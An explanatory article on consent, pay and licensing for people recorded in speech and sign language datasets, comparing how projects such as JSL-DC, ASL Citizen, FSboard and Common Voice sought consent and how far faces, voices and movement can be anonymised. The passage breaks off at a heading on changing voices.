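# Consent, Pay and Licensing for People Recorded in Speech and Sign Language Datasets

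## Recordings of people as training and test data

Speech and sign language datasets are collections of recordings of people talking or signing. Researchers and companies use them to train models, such as those that turn speech into text, and to measure how well the models work. A contributor is anyone whose voice or signing a dataset contains, whether they were paid, volunteered or were never asked. Datasets differ widely in contributors' consent, their pay, and the licence under which the recordings are released to the public. People often treat these three as one issue, which makes it hard to identify what a particular dataset does well or badly.

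### What a corpus contains

A corpus is an organised collection of language recordings, usually with transcripts or other labels. A model learns from recordings paired with the correct text. In Common Voice, which Mozilla started in 2017, volunteers read sentences off a screen, and other volunteers listen and vote on whether each recording matches its sentence. Ardila, Branson and colleagues explain in *Common Voice* (2019) that a clip enters the official sets if it gets two votes in favour before it gets two against. Each clip comes with its sentence, the vote counts, a code for the speaker and, where the speaker chose to give them, age, gender and accent. About 78 percent of the 99,724 speakers in the English release of March 2026 did not give their gender, according to Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026).

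A sign language corpus holds video, which takes more work to label because sign languages have no standard written form. The usual substitute is a gloss, a written label that borrows a word from the surrounding spoken language, such as LOBSTER, or several words where one isn't enough, such as CLIMB_LADDER. Glosses leave out details such as mouthing, the mouth movements people make while signing, which can be the only difference between two signs. *JSL-DC* (Takaki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) describes a recognition model that confused the Japanese signs for "bitter" and "spicy", which differ in mouthing, so the video has to show the signer's face. *The Sem-Lex Benchmark* (Kezar, Pontecorvo and colleagues, 2023) avoided glosses as far as possible by having labellers match each clip to a reference video of the same sign.

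How much a recording reveals about a signer's life depends on the kind of signing. *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale* (Ni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts 120 datasets into fingerspelling (spelling words letter by letter on the hand), isolated signs with one sign per video, and continuous signing. In FSboard, a fingerspelling dataset from Google, contributors spelled stock phrases and randomly generated names, street addresses and phone numbers. The Norwegian Sign Language Corpus reveals much more. Its contributors retell a picture book, but they also chat, recall the attacks of 11 September 2001 and talk about growing up deaf in Norway, as Ferrara describes in *The Community and Ethics Shaping the Norwegian Sign Language Corpus* (2026). The corpus contains about 60 hours of recordings in some 650 video files, along with background information on the signers and their consent forms.

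Linguists judge such collections by their own criteria. *Corpus research on signed languages in the Nordic countries*, by Jantunen, Mesch and Ferrara, compares the large Nordic corpora by how many signers each includes, how many signs annotators have labelled and how outsiders can get access. By these criteria, a better corpus has more signers, more detail about what each of them signed and easier access for outsiders, all of which give contributors more at stake.

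Sign language data is scarce. The largest collection, YouTube-SL-25, has 3,207 hours across 25 languages, orders of magnitude less than exists for text and audio, according to *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (2026). The speech dataset Common Voice alone had 38,932 hours in December 2025, according to Mozilla's *Release live* (2025). This shortage probably explains why engineers keep using corpora that linguists built for other purposes.

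### Where the recordings come from

The traditional method is to bring people into a laboratory or studio, record them with good equipment and pay them. Bragg, Caselli and colleagues (2021), in *The FATE Landscape of Sign Language AI Datasets*, point out that this excludes people who can't travel to the studio or who work during office hours, so contributors tend to be students and retirees. The resulting datasets are clean but small. *ASL Citizen* (Desai, Berger and colleagues, 2023) lists three laboratory datasets of isolated signs from American Sign Language (ASL), with 3, 6 and 14 contributors. Speech laboratories can get more audio from each session by recording with several microphones at once. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC, 2025) distributes a set of English interviews and phone calls in which 13 microphones recorded the same 80 hours of talk, producing 1,063 hours of audio.

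Phones, tablets and webcams let people record themselves at home. *FSboard* (Georg, Tanzer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Deaf Professional Arts Network recruited the contributors and sent them phones on loan. An app showed a phrase, and the contributor spelled it with one hand while holding the phone or after propping it up. For ASL Citizen, contributors watched a model signer perform a sign and then filmed their own version by webcam. For Sem-Lex, contributors saw a sign and produced the first three related signs that came to mind, so nobody had to copy a sign they didn't know. For JSL-DC, people took tablets home and repeated 270 Japanese signs up to 20 times each. Home recordings give engineers examples of the ordinary rooms and bad lighting that a finished product will have to handle, but they also capture whatever else is in the room.

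Some collectors don't make new recordings, because broadcasters and public bodies already hold many. *The Norwegian Parliamentary Speech Corpus* (2022) describes how the National Library of Norway published about 140 hours of parliamentary meetings from 2017 and 2018 with transcripts. For sign language, the obvious source is television with an on-screen interpreter. Ni and colleagues list one such British dataset, BOBSL, with 1,467 hours but only 39 signers. Interpreters are also an unusual sample of signers. Bragg and colleagues note that they are almost never deaf, and cite a study in which 26 to 58 percent of the utterances in a three-minute live interpretation were wrong.

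Scraping means using a program to collect recordings from websites, normally without asking the people in them. WLASL, a large and widely used dataset of ASL signs, was scraped. Kezar and colleagues list its signers' backgrounds as unknown, so a given clip may show a fluent deaf signer or a hearing student doing a class assignment.

Seven datasets show the range. Each is dated by the paper that introduced it, and the WLASL figures are from Ni and colleagues.

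| Dataset | Language | Year | Size | Contributors | How collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSboard | American Sign Language (fingerspelling) | 2024 | 266 hours | 147 | Phones on loan |
| ASL Citizen | American Sign Language | 2023 | 83,399 videos of 2,731 signs | 52 | Webcams |
| Sem-Lex | American Sign Language | 2023 | 84,568 videos | 41 | Contributors' own computers |
| JSL-DC | Japanese Sign Language | 2026 | 36,705 videos of 270 signs | 19 | Tablets on loan |
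| Norwegian Sign Language Corpus | Norwegian Sign Language | 2026 (recordings from 2007 on) | about 60 hours | 109 | Researchers filming conversations, stories and meetings |
| WLASL | American Sign Language | 2019 | 21,083 videos of 2,000 signs | 119 | Scraping |
| Common Voice | 289 languages | 2019 | 38,932 hours (December 2025) | 99,724 for English alone | Website and phone app |

The number of people in the Norwegian corpus comes from Ferrara's poster presenting it. Common Voice is still growing, and Mozilla's *Release live* for version 26.0 lists a further 598 hours of read speech.

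### Different people for training and for testing

A collector usually divides the recordings into training, validation and test sets before publishing them. Engineers train the model on the training set, which is the largest, and tune it on the smaller validation set. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use it to measure how well the model performs on recordings not used in training or tuning. When many teams score their models on the same fixed test set, it serves as a benchmark.

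The training and test sets need different people as well as different clips. If the same woman signs in both, a model can score well partly because it was fitted to her hands, her speed and her living room, so the score overstates how well it works on new signers. Desai and colleagues argue for separating people because someone who looks up a sign in a video dictionary will almost never be one of the people recorded to train it. They put 35 contributors in the training set, 6 in validation and 11 in the test set. Georg and colleagues divided theirs 117, 15 and 15, and kept the phrases separate too, although that meant discarding 29 percent of the phrases outside the stock set. JSL-DC has 15, 2 and 2. To look for bias, Kezar and colleagues chose 10 of their 41 contributors for the test set so that women and non-white signers made up a larger share of it than of the whole dataset.

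Desai and colleagues note that WLASL's videos are split at random, so the same person can appear in both the training and test sets. *On the Importance of Signer Overlap for Sign Language Detection* (2023) re-examined an existing split of the DGS Corpus, a widely available German Sign Language dataset, and estimated that 89 of the 121 people in the test set also appeared in the training set. They accounted for about two thirds of the test footage.

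For small languages, the rule can leave very few speakers to train a model on. In an early Common Voice experiment, Ardila and colleagues trained a Tatar model on 11,187 clips from three people and tested it on 64 others.

To split a dataset by person into training and test sets, the collector must know which clips belong to the same contributor, so each person's clips stay linked, by a code if not by a name. Every team that reports a score on a benchmark runs its model on the test contributors' recordings, for as long as the benchmark is in use. ASL Citizen has 11 test contributors, and JSL-DC has two.

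### Contributor, collector, host and later user

A recording involves several parties. The contributor speaks or signs. The collector plans the work, finds the people and arranges the labelling. The host stores the files and gives others access, and a later user downloads them to train or test a system. One organisation can fill more than one of these roles, as Mozilla does by collecting and hosting Common Voice. The Norwegian corpus has a separate host, CLARINO, the Norwegian branch of a European network for language data. Bragg and colleagues describe similar roles and add signing communities, since the results affect them whether or not they took part.

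Contributors normally deal only with the collector, so the terms they agreed to have to reach later users through the conditions that the collector and host attach to the files. Bragg and colleagues write that if contributors agreed only to research use, a company that obtains the videos may not use them commercially and takes on the collector's duty to store them safely. Nothing in a video file enforces these obligations, and a later user may never read the form that the contributor signed.

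### Consent, payment and licence

The agreements between these parties cover consent, payment and licensing. By consenting, contributors agree to what others will do with their face, voice and words. Payment is for the hours and skill that went into the recording. Copyright, the legal right to copy and share the film or sound file, generally belongs to whoever created the recording, and the owner can give other people permission to use it through a licence.

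Ines, an invented contributor, is a deaf primary school teacher. A university asks her to film 500 signs at home. The form explains that the videos will show her face and go online for anyone to train models on, and she agrees. The university pays her by the hour and, with her permission, publishes the videos under a public licence, so her consent, pay and licensing are all in order.

If the university has no money and Ines does the work for free, as Common Voice's readers do, her consent and the licence are still valid. Asking her to work for free may still be unfair, but that is a question of pay rather than consent or licensing.

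Suppose Ines is paid and the copyright paperwork is in order, but her consent form mentioned only "a dictionary project" and not public release. A later user who downloads the videos breaks no licence, but Ines still hasn't agreed to the public release of videos showing her face. Paying her more wouldn't fix that, and the project would need to talk to her again.

Copyright can also be a problem. Say Ines agrees to everything and receives her wage, but the best clips of her come from a television programme. The broadcaster owns the footage, so her consent doesn't allow the university to publish it. In the last case, Ines once posted a video under an open licence so that other teachers could reuse it, and a program scraped it into a dataset without anyone contacting her. The copyright may well be fine, but she wasn't paid, and people disagree about whether her choice of licence counts as consent.

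Bragg and colleagues found that parties who seem to be competing for ownership of sign language data may want different things, such as the server that stores the files, the right to sell access, or recognition that the language belongs to deaf people.

### Informed consent and ethics boards

Informed consent is voluntary agreement by someone who has understood what the researchers will do and what the risks are. The idea comes from medicine. In 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg, which had tried German doctors for experimenting on prisoners, set out ten rules for experiments on people, the first of which required the subject's voluntary consent. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 as guidance for doctors doing research. In the United States, the Belmont Report of 1979 applied the same thinking to behavioural research, which is closer to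 filming someone sign than medical research is.

Researchers at universities, and at some companies, now submit such plans to an ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, before they start. The board checks whether the risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, whether the researchers are choosing people fairly, whether the consent form tells people what they need to know, and how the team will protect private information. It can require changes or reject the plan.

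Review boards at Microsoft and Boston University reviewed the ASL Citizen project. The team checked samples of the videos against one board's list of sensitive content and found other people, certificates and religious symbols in the background. They blurred the backgrounds of 593 videos, hid a small patch of the picture in 2,933 more, and left out 513 where the blurring was inadequate or an error message was visible.

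Reviewers can also ask for safeguards that are ordinary for a single study but conflict with the purpose of a corpus. In Norway, researchers need approval from Sikt, a national agency, before they collect personal data. Ferrara recounts that Sikt at first wanted her recordings used only in the original project and not stored long term. Her corpus was meant to serve linguists and signers for decades, so she and Sikt worked out information sheets and consent forms that asked people to agree to long-term storage and to use in teaching and research.

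## How contributors are asked for consent

An ethics board reads a consent form before any contributor sees it. Whether contributors understand the form depends on who explains it, in which language, and whether anyone checks that they understood.

### From first contact to signature

Suppose the university wants Ines, the deaf teacher, to film her 500 signs for a public dataset. CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works on language in humanitarian aid, has published guidance that would help. It is for aid workers who introduce technology such as digital cash transfers to people in a crisis, but a corpus team faces many of the same problems. CLEAR Global's *The Basics* divides asking for consent into explaining the risks, checking that people have understood them, and recording their decision.

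The university first has to choose who will approach Ines. CLEAR Global's *Understand the people affected by the crisis* (2026) is a worksheet with questions for the team, such as whom the community trusts to explain technical matters and whether people feel able to refuse. Ines should probably hear about the project from a deaf researcher who signs fluently. Her head teacher would be a bad choice, because refusing could be awkward for her at work.

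The researcher then explains the project in the language Ines uses with her friends, starting with what she would have to do. CLEAR Global's *Understand the technology* (2026) lists questions the team should be able to answer by this point, including what data it collects, whether the data could identify someone, who will have access, how long it keeps the files, which risks it can't remove, and how it will ask again if the uses change. For Ines, the important answers are that her face will be on the internet, that companies as well as universities may download the videos, and that the university can't get the copies back.

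CLEAR Global advises against asking "Did you understand?", because people often say yes automatically. The researcher should instead ask contributors to explain in their own words what will happen to their videos, and let them finish before correcting anything. If a signer whose videos will be released publicly says only that they are going into a dictionary, she has missed the part about public release. CLEAR Global considers an informed refusal just as good a result as consent. It recommends giving people time to think and telling them more than once that refusing will have no negative consequences for them.

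Ines signs the form, or agrees in sign language on video, only after that. The university can use this record to prove that she agreed, but not that she understood.

CLEAR Global has some evidence that people can be willing to consent without being well informed. While its staff were preparing the guidance, community members told them they would consent to the use of AI. These people mainly worried that they wouldn't be able to use it or that it would replace human work, and most didn't know about the risks to their data and privacy. The guidance doesn't give the number of people, so this is anecdotal, but it suggests that a signature alone doesn't show that someone understands the risks.

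### Why written forms can fail deaf signers

Many deaf people sign as their main language and read a different one. Desai and colleagues point out that signers who use written English may not be working in their native language, and Takaki and colleagues describe Japanese as a second language for people who use Japanese Sign Language (JSL). About 95 percent of deaf children have hearing parents, who often don't sign well. Kezar and colleagues add that deaf children often don't get the chance to learn a sign language in early childhood, when languages are easiest to learn, which can leave them without full access to any language in those years. How well deaf adults read therefore varies a great deal, for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

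Consent forms are also hard to read. A form might state that withdrawal is "without prejudice to prior processing", which means that anything the team did with the videos before the withdrawal remains lawful. Someone reading in a second language could easily mistake this for a promise not to discriminate. A person who signs with that misunderstanding hasn't given informed consent.

A printed translation into sign language isn't possible, so the team needs a video or a person who signs. A hearing researcher could bring an interpreter, but the error rates Bragg and colleagues cite for live interpretation suggest this is a risky way to explain legal rights. Text is still useful because contributors can keep it and show it to someone else, and many deaf people read English fluently. It makes sense to offer both text and a signed explanation.

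### How four sign language projects asked

Takaki and colleagues give the fullest account of a consent process, the one used for JSL-DC. Two deaf members of the team led the introductions in person, in JSL. One had worked with deaf children in a preschool, and the other had long taught JSL to hearing students. They explained how to record on the tablet and the risks of publishing videos that show people's faces. Contributors then gave their consent in JSL. During the recording period, they could ask questions of either team member or of a third colleague who had grown up with deaf parents.

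The team also gave each contributor a withdrawal form, which they could sign and send in at any time to have their videos taken off the team's servers. It warned them that it couldn't make third parties delete copies they had already downloaded. It also told them that anyone who stopped early would get a proportionate share of the payment, and four people did stop early. The project accepted only adults because it is difficult to get consent to publish children's faces.

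In-person meetings are less practical for a project like ASL Citizen, whose contributors came from 16 US states. Desai and colleagues put ASL first in all their recruitment and consent material, using short videos. Deaf researchers found people through email lists and their own social networks and contacted them directly. Contributors knew they were helping to build a dictionary, but the files are now available for many other kinds of research. The published account describes the format of the consent videos in more detail than what contributors learned from them about public release. Desai and colleagues warn against relying on the dataset alone for translation, but their reasons are mainly technical.

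Kezar and colleagues provided the Sem-Lex consent forms online, in written English and as ASL videos, and contributors agreed that the team could share their videos in a public online repository. The recordings came from another study, about how ASL signs are related in meaning, so without this agreement the team would have had to contact everyone again before publishing a benchmark. The team could see in the videos that three participants had misunderstood the task, for example by repeating the sign in the prompt, and discarded their data. The videos would not have shown whether someone had misunderstood the consent form.

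For FSboard, Georg and colleagues left recruitment and consent to the Deaf Professional Arts Network, a non-profit deaf media company whose employees use ASL as their primary language. The consent process made clear that the dataset would be public and that contributors' faces would be identifiable. An intermediary like this can explain a Google project in fluent ASL and may already have people's trust. But the organisation they trust isn't the one that planned the dataset, so contributors need to know which of the two to contact if they have a complaint years later.

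JSL-DC and ASL Citizen both used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know. A friend's recommendation makes a project more credible, but it also makes refusing harder, especially in a small community. Someone watching a consent video alone at home can refuse without facing anyone. They can also replay the video, but they can't ask questions as they watch, as the JSL-DC contributors could. A project with enough money could send the video first and then hold a meeting.

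### A contract written for signers

In all four projects, the collectors decided how to ask for consent. The European Union of the Deaf (EUD), a non-governmental organisation based in Brussels, published a template contract in 2025 that contributors can bring to negotiations. According to EUD's *New EUD Publications on Artificial Intelligence and Sign Language*, the contract is for deaf signers whom developers, researchers or companies approach for recordings. The full text is in EUD's *Model Agreement for the Ethical Use of Sign Language Data*.

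Clauses 1 and 2 name the signer and the contractor as the parties and give the purpose, which is to develop, train and evaluate AI systems. In clause 3, the signer confirms that they are taking part voluntarily, that they have received clear and accessible information about the purpose, the technology and possible future uses, and that they know they can withdraw consent for future uses. The clause does not specify whether the information comes in writing or in sign language, so a signer may want to ask for a video.

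Clause 4 allows the contractor to record the signer and use the recordings only for systems that interpret or translate sign language, and any reuse has to fit that purpose. The permission is non-exclusive, so the signer can also record for others, and non-transferable, so the contractor can't pass it on to others. The contractor may not use the recordings in advertising, resell them or license them commercially. It also may not train AI without safeguards for the language and its culture.

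Clause 5 makes the permission worldwide and has a blank for the number of years, with "indefinite" as the alternative. The "indefinite" option conflicts with clause 9A, under which the signer grants no indefinite rights and every permission must have an end date. Anyone using the template should fill in a number of years.

Under clause 6, the contractor may not edit a recording in a way that changes its meaning, and any subtitles or labels must be accurate and neutral. Under clause 7, the signer can ask to be named or to stay anonymous, and keeps their moral rights, an author's personal rights to be credited and to object to harmful changes. Under clause 9, which covers privacy, the contractor agrees to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, or the national equivalent. It also acknowledges that facial expressions, eye gaze and hand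 movements are sensitive biometric features, which can identify someone. It must store the recordings securely, get further written permission before sharing them with anyone else, and delete or anonymise them on request where technically possible.

Under Clause 9A, the contractor needs separate written permission to make an avatar (an animated figure) that looks like the signer, or to clone their signing. Training a system to produce new signing in the signer's style requires a separate contract. The signer can ask how the contractor is using their likeness, and can ask for their data to be removed from systems whose bad translations could damage their reputation. For example, a deaf newsreader's reputation could suffer if an avatar with her face gave wrong medical advice.

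Clause 10 requires the contractor to notify the signer before reusing the recordings in a new project or dataset, so that the signer can approve or withdraw. The signer can also request a record of past uses. Under clause 11, the signer can complain, ask for a person to review how the contractor has used their data, and seek help from the EUD. Clause 13 lets the parties choose which country's law applies and requires them to try to settle disputes amicably before going to court.

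The EUD published Venade's *Ethical Framework on AI and Sign Language* alongside the contract. Two of its 15 principles bear directly on consent. Principle 10 requires informed and voluntary consent before data collection, and renewed consent for any use beyond the original intent. Read literally, this would require a linguist with a new research question to ask every signer again. Principle 13 requires "explicit, prior, and separate written authorisation" before anyone clones a signer or reproduces them as an avatar, so agreeing to help train a recognition system does not count as agreeing to an avatar.

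The template doesn't suit open release. Takaki et al. and Georg et al. chose CC BY 4.0, a public licence that lets anyone copy, share and sell the material as long as they give credit. A contractor who had signed the template couldn't use that licence, because contractors may not transfer their permission, license the recordings commercially or share them without further written consent. The template is also limited to interpretation and translation, which excludes a learning game, a sign dictionary and a fingerspelling keyboard. It works better for a company that keeps its recordings in-house. For a public dataset, its main use is to show contributors how much control they are giving up.

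### Speech volunteers

Common Voice volunteers can go straight to the website, where they accept terms of use and a privacy notice on screen. According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Mozilla Common Voice Dataset*, volunteers don't need an account, the terms set age limits, and Mozilla keeps a list of downloaders so that it can act on deletion requests. The privacy notice, which Mozilla updated on 10 December 2025, covers how Mozilla collects, uses and publicly shares the recordings and any demographic details volunteers choose to give, according to a summary by the contract-drafting site git.law. Mozilla releases the data under CC0, which lets anyone use it for any purpose without giving credit.

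Contributors who open an account provide a username, an email address and a password. Mozilla's *Common Voice accounts* lists a picture as optional, like the demographic details. Common Voice's *Community Playbook*, a welcome guide for new volunteers, describes a publicly available dataset that people can use to build voice applications. Volunteers who read this know the most important fact, that the recordings are public. But accepting terms on a screen is a weaker test of understanding than a meeting in JSL.

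Whether a quick online agreement is enough depends partly on how much a voice reveals. Mozilla distributes the recordings through a platform called Mozilla Data Collective, whose *Privacy Policy* says the dataset contains no personal data because a listener couldn't reasonably link the clips to anyone. CLEAR Global's *7.2 Legal issues* says a voice recording is personal data even without a name, since it can reveal the speaker's gender, age or origin. If Mozilla is right, a quick online agreement is roughly in proportion to the risk, but if CLEAR Global is right, volunteers should hear about the risk before they record. On the page for its Hausa release, Common Voice (2025) forbids users to try to work out who the speakers are, which suggests that Mozilla sees some risk of them being identified.

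CLEAR Global's view comes from running its own speech project. Its *1.2 TWB Voice* introduces a platform it set up in 2025 to collect recordings in low-resource languages, which have little data for training models. CLEAR Global began with Hausa, Kanuri and Shuwa Arabic, and published a playbook for others who want to do the same.

CLEAR Global's *7.3 Informed consent* describes the playbook's two-step consent process. People first register and accept the general terms and privacy policy. They then accept a consent form specific to voice data, which covers how CLEAR Global will use the recordings, how reviewers will check them, and the right to withdraw consent and have the data deleted. Contributors can also ask for information about downloads of their data. CLEAR Global's *6.2 Guidelines for onboarding* adds that nobody can start a task until they have scrolled through the whole form. This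 is better than a box people can tick without opening the document, but it doesn't ensure that they read the form.

Personal contact probably does more to help contributors understand the process. CLEAR Global employs experienced linguists, called Language Leads, as contributors' first point of contact. They show newcomers how the platform works in person, and contributors can ask questions in WhatsApp groups. CLEAR Global's *6.3 Approaches to community engagement* describes how the Language Leads adapt standard messages and add some of the local language.

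People who read little are harder to include. CLEAR Global's *6.1 Identifying contributor profiles* recommends recruiting people with basic digital literacy, which leaves out some of those who would gain most from technology they can talk to. CLEAR Global's humanitarian worksheets suggest using conversation, drawings, audio and stories in place of text. They also note that when a phone is shared, other members of the household might see or hear what someone has contributed. *Inclusive Access*, from the playbook of the African-language research network Masakhane, advises coordinators to use plain language and to demonstrate a task live before asking anyone to read about it alone. Following all this advice, a Language Lead would talk through the form in Hausa and then ask the contributor to explain it back.

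TWB Voice also needs to explain some things that contributors may not expect. CLEAR Global's *7.4 Downloading data for publishing* reports that the project publishes rejected and unchecked recordings in separate subsets, though a contributor could reasonably assume that rejected clips are discarded. Each recording also comes with the speaker's year of birth, country, gender and education level. CLEAR Global introduces the platform as a way to build both speech recognition and synthetic speech, but people who download the data must agree to use it only for training speech recognition. Contributors should know about this restriction because it rules out voice cloning, in which a model learns to speak in a particular person's voice.

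### What a form for open release should cover

Anyone whose recordings will go into a public dataset should learn the points in the table below before agreeing. A "yes" means that the project's consent process covers the point, according to published descriptions. These descriptions are often only a sentence or two long, so the consent form may cover a point even if its cell is empty.

| What the contributor should know | JSL-DC | ASL Citizen | Sem-Lex | FSboard | Common Voice | TWB Voice |
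|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the recordings are for | | yes | | | yes | yes |
| That the recordings will be public | yes | | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| That people may recognise their face or voice | yes | | | yes | | |
| Which public licence applies | yes | | | | yes | |
| Which personal details accompany the recordings | | | | | yes | |
| Whether others may imitate their face, voice or signing | | | | | | |
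| How to withdraw | yes | | | | yes | yes |
| That the team can't recall copies others have downloaded | yes | | | | | |
| Whom to contact with questions or complaints | yes | | | | | yes |

The row on imitation is empty. Georg and colleagues ask people who download FSboard not to make deepfakes of the signers, but contributors should know that the team cannot guarantee this. A form can address imitation directly. The *Privacy Policy* for voice donors from Kyutai, a French AI laboratory, lists training speech synthesis models and releasing a public dataset as separate purposes, each requiring the donor's consent. The policy states that the first purpose involves synthetic recordings of the donor's voice, and that Kyutai keeps the data for 15 years unless the donor withdraws sooner.

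## Why faces and voices cannot simply be removed

Deleting names, the usual way researchers protect the people they study, can work for a table of exam marks, but a recording of a face or voice identifies someone without a name. FSboard's videos have no names attached, but the consent process still had to warn contributors that people would be able to recognise them. Signers are especially easy to recognise because, as Bragg, Koller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exploring Collection of Sign Language Datasets*, deaf communities are small and their members often know one another. If Ines, the deaf teacher, films her 500 signs under a code number, her former pupils will still know who she is.

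A collector could hide the face or change the voice. The Deaf Center at Boston University considers sign language data "impossible to anonymize". Whether that is right depends on how much useful information a dataset loses when faces are hidden and how identifiable the signers remain.

### What the face adds to a sign

Signers use their eyebrows, gaze, mouth and head posture for grammar as well as emotion. In ASL, raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. The Japanese signs for "scared" and "cold" differ only in mouthing. Blurring the face therefore removes part of the language, and how much that matters depends on the task.

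Georg and colleagues measured how much accuracy a fingerspelling model loses without the face and body. A program called MediaPipe Holistic first finds points, known as landmarks, on the hands, body and face in each frame, and the model turns their coordinates, rather than the video itself, into text. The character error rate was 11.1 percent with all the landmarks, 12.0 percent without the face, and 12.5 percent without the face and body. Phrases in FSboard average about 21 characters, so dropping the face caused roughly one extra wrong character in every five phrases.

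The loss is small because people can read fingerspelling from the hands alone, which isn't true of most signing. Georg and colleagues attribute the difference to lipreading cues, which vary between signers, and think the difference could grow with more data. Some contributors also wore masks or held the phone with their face out of frame, so the model probably had less to learn from faces than it would in a tidier dataset. The team published the faces unblurred because mouthing can help with recognition.

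The JSL-DC experiment looked at the signs for which the mouth matters most, 22 of 270 that linguists judged impossible to tell apart by handshape alone. On these, the best existing video model had an F1 score of 53.5 out of 100. The score falls when a model misses a sign or reports one wrongly. Takaki and colleagues then added a lipreading component. Whenever the model predicted one of the 16 signs that differ in mouthing, the component used the signer's mouth movements to choose between that sign and those easily confused with it. The F1 score on the 22 signs rose to 63.3. "Stop" improved by about 42 points, while "happy" and "fun" didn't improve at all. The test set had only two signers, so the exact figures could easily change with other people.

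Takaki and colleagues didn't hide any faces in this experiment, so it doesn't measure how masking would affect the score. The existing model already used facial features, and the lipreading component extracted more information from them. Blurring the faces would remove that improvement, along with any benefit the existing model already got from the face, which the experiment didn't measure. The score on the other 248 signs stayed at 95.5 only because the lipreading component wasn't used on them, and the face may matter for some of those signs too.

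### Filters that signers tried

Bragg, Koller and colleagues tested masking on people and on a model that recognises whole sentences. They first ran a ten-minute web study with 61 ASL users, of whom 34 were deaf or hard of hearing and 25 were hearing. Participants signed HELLO to their webcam three times while watching themselves on screen, first with the picture unaltered, then with a filter that flattened the whole frame into grey shading, and finally with an animated tiger's head covering the face. The site recorded nothing, but it asked participants to imagine that it had and to say whether they would let three recipients use the video to make apps respond to ASL. The table shows the percentage who said yes.

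| Video | Deaf advocacy group at a company | Deaf Studies group at a university | Public website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90 | 89 | 36 |
| Whole frame shaded | 87 | 87 | 56 |
| Tiger's head | 64 | 64 | 46 |

For private use, the filters only made people less willing to take part. Some participants objected that the tiger's head hid facial expressions, which signers need for context. For public release, shading raised the number of people willing to take part from 22 to 34. The most common worry was misuse, such as someone turning the videos into memes or fake profiles. 61 percent shared this worry, and 39 percent worried that people would recognise them. When asked what other changes would help, deaf and hard-of-hearing participants most often chose being replaced by a cartoon character, and several people wanted one that kept their expressions.

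Twelve extra people is a small number, and participants were answering about an imaginary video. Who would receive the video had a large effect on willingness, but the overall effect of shading was not statistically significant. The study didn't test whether a friend could recognise someone through the shading. A filter could make people more willing to contribute without making them much safer, so a consent form that offers one should explain that it may not hide much.

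In the second half of the study, Bragg and colleagues used German television weather forecasts with sign language interpretation. They trained a model on eight interpreters, tuned it on one of them and tested it on a ninth signer. They shaded either the face or the whole frame, and repeated the training with less data. The table gives the word error rate on the test signer. This is the number of wrong, missing and extra signs as a percentage of the signs in the correct transcript.

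| Training data | Unaltered video | Face shaded | Whole frame shaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.0 | 43.7 | 48.9 |
| Three quarters | 45.7 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| Half | 50.6 | 54.4 | 54.9 |

With all the data, shading the face raised the error rate by less than a point. With less data it raised it by about four points, and shading the whole frame raised it by four to six points regardless of the amount of data. The team hoped that filters would attract enough extra contributors to make up for this, and the study allows a rough check. About 50% more people were willing to contribute publicly if the whole frame was shaded. Going from half the data unaltered to three quarters of the data shaded is also a 50% increase, and the error rate went from 50.6 to 51.1. On these figures, the extra recordings roughly make up for the harm from shading but bring no further gain.

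Recruiting new people might help more than the experiment suggests, because the experiment only added sentences from the same eight interpreters. But a model that gets more than 40 percent of signs wrong may not yet have learned much from the face, and a more accurate one could lose more from filtering. The team also tested each model on video with the same filter it was trained on, so a finished app would have to filter its users' video too.

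### What ASL Citizen blurred

ASL Citizen (Desai et al.) keeps every contributor's face visible but blurs or leaves out other content. Software first deleted 50 empty videos, which were very small files or had no person in them. Reviewers then watched the first and last videos that each contributor recorded each day, along with random samples. Of the 593 videos with blurred backgrounds, software detected a second person in 268 and missed one in 32, and the other 293 had other sensitive content. The 2,933 videos with a small blurred patch all came from one contributor, who had personal content in the same part of the picture each time. The dataset also leaves out 513 videos and a contributor who had recorded many videos without a sign in them. Finally, reviewers went through all the videos again.

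The software found 268 of the 300 videos known to show a second person (89 percent), so the manual review was necessary. The process mainly protects people who never agreed to appear, such as a contributor's children, and keeps private details about the contributor out of the background, but it does not stop anyone recognising the contributor. The JSL-DC team tried to prevent such details from being recorded by asking people to film where nothing in the background could reveal their address, and its reviewers rejected any videos that still showed personal information.

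### Releasing movement without the video

A collector can also make a pose-only release, which keeps the video private and publishes only the landmarks as a moving stick figure. Models that recognise single signs lose little accuracy when they use landmarks instead of video. On ASL Citizen, a model that used 27 points on the signer's body recognised 59.5 percent of signs correctly, compared with 63.1 percent for a model that used video. On JSL-DC, the landmark and video versions of the strongest existing model scored 91.6 and 91.9 percent.

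Landmarks are only as accurate as the software that found them. Takaki and colleagues note that programs like MediaPipe are poor at judging depth and have trouble when one hand hides the other. If the collector publishes only the landmarks, later researchers can't go back to the video with better software. Landmarks for the whole face would keep more of the grammar, but they would also record the shape of the face.

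People can be identified from the way they move, even when they appear only as stick figures. Most of the evidence comes from datasets of everyday actions. In *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* (2021), models identified the person about 80 percent of the time and their gender 87 percent of the time. *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* (2024) reports an identification rate of 85 percent. It also tests ways of transferring one person's movement onto another body, which reduced the rate to between 6 and 20 percent.

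Those lower figures probably understate the risk, because the attacking model was trained on the original movements, not the disguised ones. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a model trained on the original data identified the person in about 10 percent of the disguised clips, while the strongest model that adapted to the disguise did so in 49.3 percent. Guessing among the 40 people would give 2.5 percent. Some individuals were also much easier to identify than others, so an average is a poor guide to the risk for any one contributor.

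None of these people were signing, but signers probably aren't safer. *Pose-Based Sign Language Appearance Transfer* (2024) altered stick figures so that one signer took on the proportions of another. This made it harder for a model to tell who was signing, so the original figures did contain clues to identity. It also made the signs slightly harder to recognise. The attacks only work if the model has learned from examples of the people it is looking for. For someone like Ines, who may have posted videos of herself, those examples could be easy to find.

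No method described here reliably hides a signer's identity while keeping everything they signed, so the BU Deaf Center's "impossible" is fair as practical advice, though it may be too strong as a prediction.

### Changing a voice

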